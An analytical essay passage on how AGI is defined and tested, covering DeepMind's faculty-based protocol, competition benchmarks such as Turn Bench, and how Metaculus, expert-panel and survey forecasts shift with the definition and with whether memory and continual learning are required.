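where *a* is the test-taker's ability, *d* is the question's difficulty on the same scale, and *e* is about 2.718. Someone whose ability is 2 points above a question's difficulty has an 88 percent chance of getting it right, and at 4 points above the chance is 98 percent. The method therefore assumes that anyone who can do the hard questions can nearly always do the easy ones. That is roughly true of people within one ability. It's a risky assumption for systems that can do research mathematics and miscount the objects in a picture, so testers would have to check whether the questions that are hard for people are also hard for machines.

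A mind that has every faculty but is weak in them scores badly on the protocol. Burnell and colleagues say that a system below the human median on even one faculty has "significant cognitive weaknesses". A system at the 20th percentile on all ten would have every faculty and outperform a fifth of educated adults on each, yet it would count as significantly weak in all ten. By the same rule, half of all adults have a significantly weak memory. The label is fair for judging whether a machine matches a typical person, which Legg's minimal AGI also requires, but it doesn't show whether the machine has each faculty.

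### Results from the competition

The profiles in DeepMind's paper describe hypothetical systems. To get real tests, the company ran a public competition from March to April 2026, with $200,000 in prizes. According to the announcement by Burnell and Kelly, the competition covered the five faculties with the largest gaps in testing: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition.

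zxsimon, one of the winners, describes their entry, Turn Bench, in the blog post *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*. Turn Bench won a prize for executive functions and consists of simple games whose rules or goals change partway through. In one set, the player can either gather resources each turn or spend several turns building a farm that produces them automatically. After the goal changes, the farm may no longer be worth finishing.

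In one game, Claude Haiku, a small Anthropic model, had spent five days on a farm that could no longer be ready in time. It wrote that this had been a critical mistake and that it should have gathered gold instead. Then it wrote "I must finish what I started" and kept building. The model would have earned credit for noticing its error on a test that only required a description, even though noticing did not change what it did in the game.

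The other set is a battle game in which the player has to discover which creatures do well against which. Another small model, Qwen3-30B, found an ideal match on its third turn but kept testing worse ones until about turn 13. By then the game had reversed which creatures were effective, and the model stuck with poor choices. All five people who tried the games found them trivial. Five people fall far short of the representative sample that DeepMind wants, but the contrast with the models is believable because the games need only elementary arithmetic and some attention.

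The same team also entered the metacognition track, and zxsimon describes using bets to measure confidence. Instead of asking how sure a model is, the tester lets it answer or abstain, with money at stake. If a right answer wins *w* and a wrong one loses *l*, a player who wants to maximise expected winnings should answer only when

chance of being right > *l* / (*w* + *l*)

With a prize of $1 for a right answer and a penalty of $3 for a wrong one, a model should answer only if it is more than 75 percent sure. By varying the penalty and recording when the model answers, the tester can estimate how confident it is. This assumes that the model maximizes its expected winnings regardless of risk, which people often don't do.

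The post acknowledges that such scores depend on both a model's ability and how well the prompt draws that ability out, so a low score may result from a poor prompt. There is also little evidence that doing well at small games predicts doing well at real work. Psychologists have studied the link between people's test scores and their success in jobs for decades, but little comparable research exists for language models.

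### If a capacity never shows

A defender of performance-based definitions might reply that every capacity must eventually show up in performance. If two systems did equally well at every possible task, including tasks that last for months, nobody could verify that only one of them had a memory, and it would be hard to explain why the difference mattered.

I think this is correct. Asking a system what happened last Tuesday also tests its performance, so DeepMind's rule of judging a system by what it does already covers such questions. Anyone who claims that a system lacks a capacity should be able to name a task it would fail as a result.

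A benchmark can include only a small sample of possible tasks, so a machine that does well on it may still lack a capacity that every human candidate has. Testers can use a list of capacities to decide which extra tasks to set.

The pass mark depends on what the tester wants to find out. A company using Ng's test to decide whether to replace its call-centre staff should compare the AI with a skilled operator. Someone who wanted to know whether the AI could learn and remember could use the same calls, but compare it with an identical copy that had missed Monday's training. If the AI handled Wednesday's calls clearly better than the copy did, it would have learned something from the training and remembered it, even if customers still preferred a human operator.

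## How much do forecasts depend on the definition?

Two AGI forecasts that are 22 years apart use different definitions of AGI. Shane Legg gives a 50 percent chance of minimal AGI by 2028, by which he means a machine that can do the mental tasks a typical person can do. A panel of AI experts in spring 2026 had a median date of 2050 for a machine that beats a top professional in every desk job.

Legg's dates also depend on which level of AGI he means. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports that he expects full AGI, his next level, three to six years after minimal AGI.

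### What each forecast predicts

Metaculus, a website that pools forecasts from its users, has two questions about AGI. The easier one, once titled *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, now asks about the first "weakly general AI". It requires a single system that can

- pass a Turing test of the kind set for the Loebner Prize
- answer 90 percent of questions like "The letter didn't fit in the envelope because it was too small. What was too small?"
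- match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, from pictures of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data
- learn the video game Montezuma's Revenge well enough to explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play

The system must also be able to do things like explain its exam answers, so developers can't just bundle four specialist programs together.

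In late October 2026 the median forecast was September 2027, and forecasters gave a 25% chance to dates before 23 September 2026. They could include past dates because the answer is the day someone first publicly described the system, even if the judges accept it later. The SAT rule could delay the answer for a reason unrelated to ability, since training data drawn from much of the web probably includes more than ten SAT exams.

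The harder question is when the "first general AI system" will be devised. According to a copy of the question on the prediction market Manifold, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, the system must pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, assemble a detailed model car, average 90 percent on questions from a wide range of academic subjects, and solve 90 percent of a set of programming problems at the first attempt. The Metaculus median is November 2030, and the middle half of the forecast runs from March 2028 to October 2036.

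The expert panel's date comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The institute defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. Running it can cost at most five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

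The median expert gives an 80 percent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. The median date of 2050 applies only if that happens. Someone with these views would give a 40 percent chance by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5) and wouldn't reach 50 percent until about 2057. Superforecasters, who have strong records of prediction, also give 80 percent, with a median date of 2047.

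Predicting when a panel will agree that AGI exists also isn't quite the same as predicting when AGI will exist. The Forecasting Research Institute revised *Introducing LEAP*, which described an earlier round of the survey, after critics objected to a similar confusion in it.

AI Impacts, a research group, surveys researchers who have published at leading AI venues. It defines "high-level machine intelligence" as AI that can, without help, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report on the fourth survey, respondents gave this a 50 percent chance by 2042. The date was 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey.

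AI Impacts published the fourth survey in September 2026 but collected the answers in December 2024, before most of the results on agents described so far. Only about 10 percent of those invited replied, and researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less.

### Which capacities would each event require?

The table compares each event with the five capacities of the all-round system imagined at the start. "Memory" here means memory that lasts for days.

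| Event | Middle estimate | Memory | Analogy | Conversation | Learning | Extended reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legg's minimal AGI | 2028 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weakly general AI | 2027 | No | No | A short chat | One game | Some, in the game |
| First general AI system | 2030 | No | If a judge asks | Two hours | If a judge asks | Some, to build the car |
| Forecasting Research Institute's AGI | 2050, if it comes by 2100 | In practice | In practice | In practice | In practice | In practice |
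| High-level machine intelligence | 2042 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The entries for the institute's AGI are marked "in practice" because its definition lists jobs rather than capacities. A system could skip a tenth of the tasks in each occupation and still meet the definition, but it would struggle to outperform the best lawyers and managers if it couldn't remember what happened last week.

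None of these forecasts is about a weak but complete mind, but some of them imply a minimum chance of one by a given date. Any system that met Legg's standard would have all five capacities, so someone who gives minimal AGI a 50 percent chance by 2028 should give a weaker complete mind at least that much. By the same reasoning, the expert panel's answers imply at least a 20 percent chance by 2039, because the median answers put the chance of AGI at 80 percent and the chance that it arrives by 2039, if it arrives at all, at 25 percent.

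The Metaculus forecasts set no such limit. A system could pass every test for weakly general AI and forget everything about them the next day, so those tests could be passed years before anyone builds a complete mind. They could also be passed afterwards, since a complete but weak mind might do badly on one of them, such as the SAT.

### When the same people answer two questions

Legg and the panel differ in both their definitions and their opinions, so comparing their forecasts doesn't isolate the effect of the definition. Comparing two answers from the same people, one for each definition, shows that effect more clearly.

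The Forecasting Research Institute also asked its panel when an AI would succeed 80 percent of the time on software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median expert said 2030, and the median superforecaster said 2028. Both groups put AGI about 20 years after a system that can reliably do a day's programming. The panel did not answer Legg's question, but a gap that large makes it plausible that much of the 22 years comes from the definition.

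In *My AI Opinions* on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander forecasts AI's ability to do jobs separately from its use in them. He gives a 50 percent chance that by 2034 AI will be intelligent enough to do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs, but only a 50 percent chance that it will actually be doing half of those jobs within ten years of that. A reader who confused the two dates could misstate his view by a decade.

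Besides high-level machine intelligence, AI Impacts asks about "full automation of labor", when machines could do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. The even-chance date for full automation is 2098, 56 years after the date for high-level machine intelligence. The second date shouldn't be later, because occupations consist of tasks, and a machine that can do every task can do every occupation.

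*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review, attributes the gap to full automation requiring economic deployment as well as capability. The survey's wording doesn't support that, because the organisers asked only when such machines "could be built". Different participants answered the two questions, so nobody had to notice the contradiction. The organisers don't know why the gap is so large. Perhaps people asked about tasks think of writing and coding, while people asked about occupations think of nurses and plumbers.

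One response is to combine the two forecasts. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* did this with the 2023 survey and got a median of 2073. It also found that journalists and others had reported the earlier date, for tasks, far more often than the later one. The combined figure is less misleading than either date alone, but we can't tell from it which question respondents understood better.

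### When everyone answers the same question

Experts still disagree a lot when the definition is fixed. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) analysed forecasts by the institute's experts on many questions about AI. About half of the variation came from each expert's own uncertainty, and the rest came from disagreement between experts who had read the same question.

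In a smaller poll in October 2026, researchers disagreed widely even though they were all given the same definition. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the publication Cybernews asked 103 researchers about AI that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. About 22 percent said it already existed, another 24 percent expected it within two years, and 4 percent thought nobody could ever build it. The sample wasn't representative.

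People also change their minds while the question stays the same. In August 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) was April 2027. By June 2026 it had moved to June 2028, and by October it had returned to 2027.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, defines an "Automated Coder" as AI so useful that an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it for software engineering. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for this had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. One reason was faster growth in METR's time horizons. Another was that he now thought an 80 percent horizon of one year would be enough, rather than three years.

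That second change concerned how to connect a benchmark to the event being forecast, a problem for every forecast of this kind. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say they don't know what time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies.

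Accuracy on near-term questions hasn't settled who is right about AGI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 with people who expected it later. Those who expected it later predicted the year's progress slightly better, but the difference could easily have been chance. Two people can also agree about next year's benchmark scores and still disagree about how much of general intelligence the benchmarks fail to measure.

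### The last capacity to arrive

A complete mind needs every capacity on its list, so it arrives when the last one does. Suppose each of five capacities has an 80 percent chance of arriving by some year. If their arrivals are independent, then

chance of all five = 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.8⁵ ≈ 33%

If all five are achieved together or not at all, perhaps because they depend on one discovery, the chance of achieving the whole set is 80 percent. It can't be higher, because the set isn't complete until the last of the five is achieved.

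Forecast dates depend heavily on whether the definition requires one capacity or all of them. If five independent capacities each have a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2030, the chance that all five arrive by then is about 3 percent. For an even chance of having all five, each would need a chance of about 87 percent (0.87⁵ ≈ 0.5). Someone who forecasts each capacity separately and then uses a typical date for the full set will be much too early, unless the arrival dates are strongly correlated.

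Partial links give results in between. Suppose there is an even chance that AI progress goes well generally, in which case each capacity has a 95 percent chance, and otherwise each has 65 percent. Each still has an 80 percent chance overall, but all five now have about 44 percent:

(0.95⁵ + 0.65⁵) / 2 ≈ 0.44

There is good evidence that AI's progress on different tasks is linked. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had experienced workers make more than 60,000 evaluations of AI on text-based job tasks. They mostly found "rising tides", where ability improves steadily across many tasks, rather than "crashing waves", where it jumps suddenly on a narrow set. On tasks that take people about an hour and a half, AI's success rate rose from about 60 percent in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70 percent by the third quarter of 2025.

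But Mertens and colleagues chose tasks that a language model could plausibly do from text. That leaves out the work most likely to expose a missing capacity, such as getting better at handling one company's invoices over a month. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) also describes steady improvement, but stresses that a model can beat experts at one task and fail at a similar one. It cites an experiment with 758 consultants in which using a model greatly improved their work on tasks within its abilities, but worsened it on a similarly difficult task outside them.

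The scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5 suggest two groups of capacities. Conversation, analogy and extended reasoning have improved with more and better training, so they probably improve together. Lasting memory and continued learning depend on what happens after training, and scores for both stayed at zero for the model alone. These two also depend on each other, since a system without lasting memory can't retain a new skill.

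If the capacities within each group arrived together and the two groups were independent, the chance in the example would be 64 percent (0.8 × 0.8). The groups aren't fully independent, because a shortage of computing power or a long pause in training would delay both. The links within each group aren't perfect either, since agents have trouble acting on what they remember. About 60 percent therefore seems more reasonable than either extreme.

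An 80 percent chance for every capacity is only a convenient assumption, though. If conversation, analogy and reasoning each had a 99 percent chance, memory 90 percent and learning 60 percent, the chance of all five would be about 52 percent if they were independent, and at most 60 percent however they were related. Almost all the uncertainty about a complete mind would then come from learning.

### Can developers add what is missing?

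Seth Herd argues in *Real AGI* that the remaining capacities are easy to add compared with developing language models. In the comments, he said that five years, or about 2029, was well within his timeline. He pointed to OpenAI's o1, then new, as proof that reasoning was straightforward to add once the underlying language model was good enough. He also expected someone to release better episodic memory soon.

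One commenter thought five years was too soon and wasn't convinced that agents built on language models were useful for anything. Herd wasn't convinced either, but said they would become useful.

He was right about that. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that by November 2026 Claude was writing more than 90 percent of the code Anthropic merged. Reasoning has also developed much as he expected, and agents have progressed from tasks that take minutes to tasks that take many hours. Memory stores have become useful, although agents still often fail to do what they intended to do days earlier. His central claim also held, since none of this required replacing the language model.

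Learning is harder to judge. Models now learn well within a session, and experiments have reduced the damage that new training does to old skills. But Herd proposed training a model continuously on its own work, and in February 2026 Demis Hassabis still described models as frozen after release. Herd's five years haven't passed, so the claim is unproven but could still turn out to be right.

The blog post *Continual Learning* takes the opposite view. It argues that researchers can extrapolate progress in language or vision from past results, but that long-term memory and continual learning stand at zero "with no measurable trajectory forward". If AGI needs them, any confident date for its arrival is unfounded.

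That argument was weak from the start, because the zero followed from the design of the released models and was no evidence about progress in the laboratory. Researchers can now measure, for example, the share of old knowledge that a model loses when it learns new facts. But there is still no single test, repeated over several years, that shows how fast the ability is improving. Until there is, the post is right that precise dates shouldn't be trusted, though a forecaster can still give a wide range without a trend.

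Researchers can also think that AGI needs a new method and still expect it soon. In the Cybernews poll, 54 of the 103 researchers said that AGI required a fundamental breakthrough, and 68 said that it already existed or would within five years. At least 19 people must have said both, so they must think that the breakthrough has happened or will happen soon.

AI itself might speed up the search. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites a METR estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration due to AI. METR wouldn't be surprised by any speedup from 1.3 to 3 times. In response, everyone in the forecasting group now expects a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development. That is roughly the point at which a company would choose automated researchers alone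 over the best human team without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given it a 50 percent chance before 2029.

If people would have needed ten more years to build AI that keeps learning after training, doubling the pace of progress would cut that to five. But the estimate covers AI progress as a whole, and much of the speedup may come from writing code and running experiments faster. It might be smaller for a problem that still needs a good idea.

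### Would the first complete mind matter?

The automated researcher may arrive before the complete mind, and it would probably have larger effects. A company can automate its programming without a system that remembers a birthday party, and a complete mind only as capable as a seven-year-old's would add very little to AI research. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* says that frontier companies are close to handing AI systems the execution of this research, including writing code, filtering training data and scoring models' answers. In November 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour.

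The argument for caring about the first complete mind is that it could get better at its work. Suppose it starts at 40 on some scale of usefulness and improves by 3 percent a month, while a system that no longer learns stays at 90. The learner would overtake it in a little over two years. A company could also copy what one system had learned to thousands of others, which isn't possible with people.

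However, frozen systems don't stay at 90, because companies keep replacing them. The large rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores took about six months and didn't require any model to learn after its release. A system that learns from experience has to improve faster than its developers can train a successor, and a weak learner probably wouldn't.

Forecasters on Metaculus expect rapid change after the first general systems. Their median forecast for the gap between weak AGI and the first superintelligent AI is 28 months, though the middle half of the forecast runs from 8 months to nearly 10 years. Chan, Gabriel and colleagues (2026), a Google DeepMind team that includes Legg, describe human-level AGI as a "next-decade target" for many of the largest AI organisations and examine how AI might keep developing beyond it.

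The first complete mind may start with advanced skills that a child lacks. If lasting memory and learning come last, developers will probably add them to a system that can already write software and solve research-level mathematics. The system might remember the previous week badly and learn slowly from its mistakes, but even slow learning would build on abilities that few people have.
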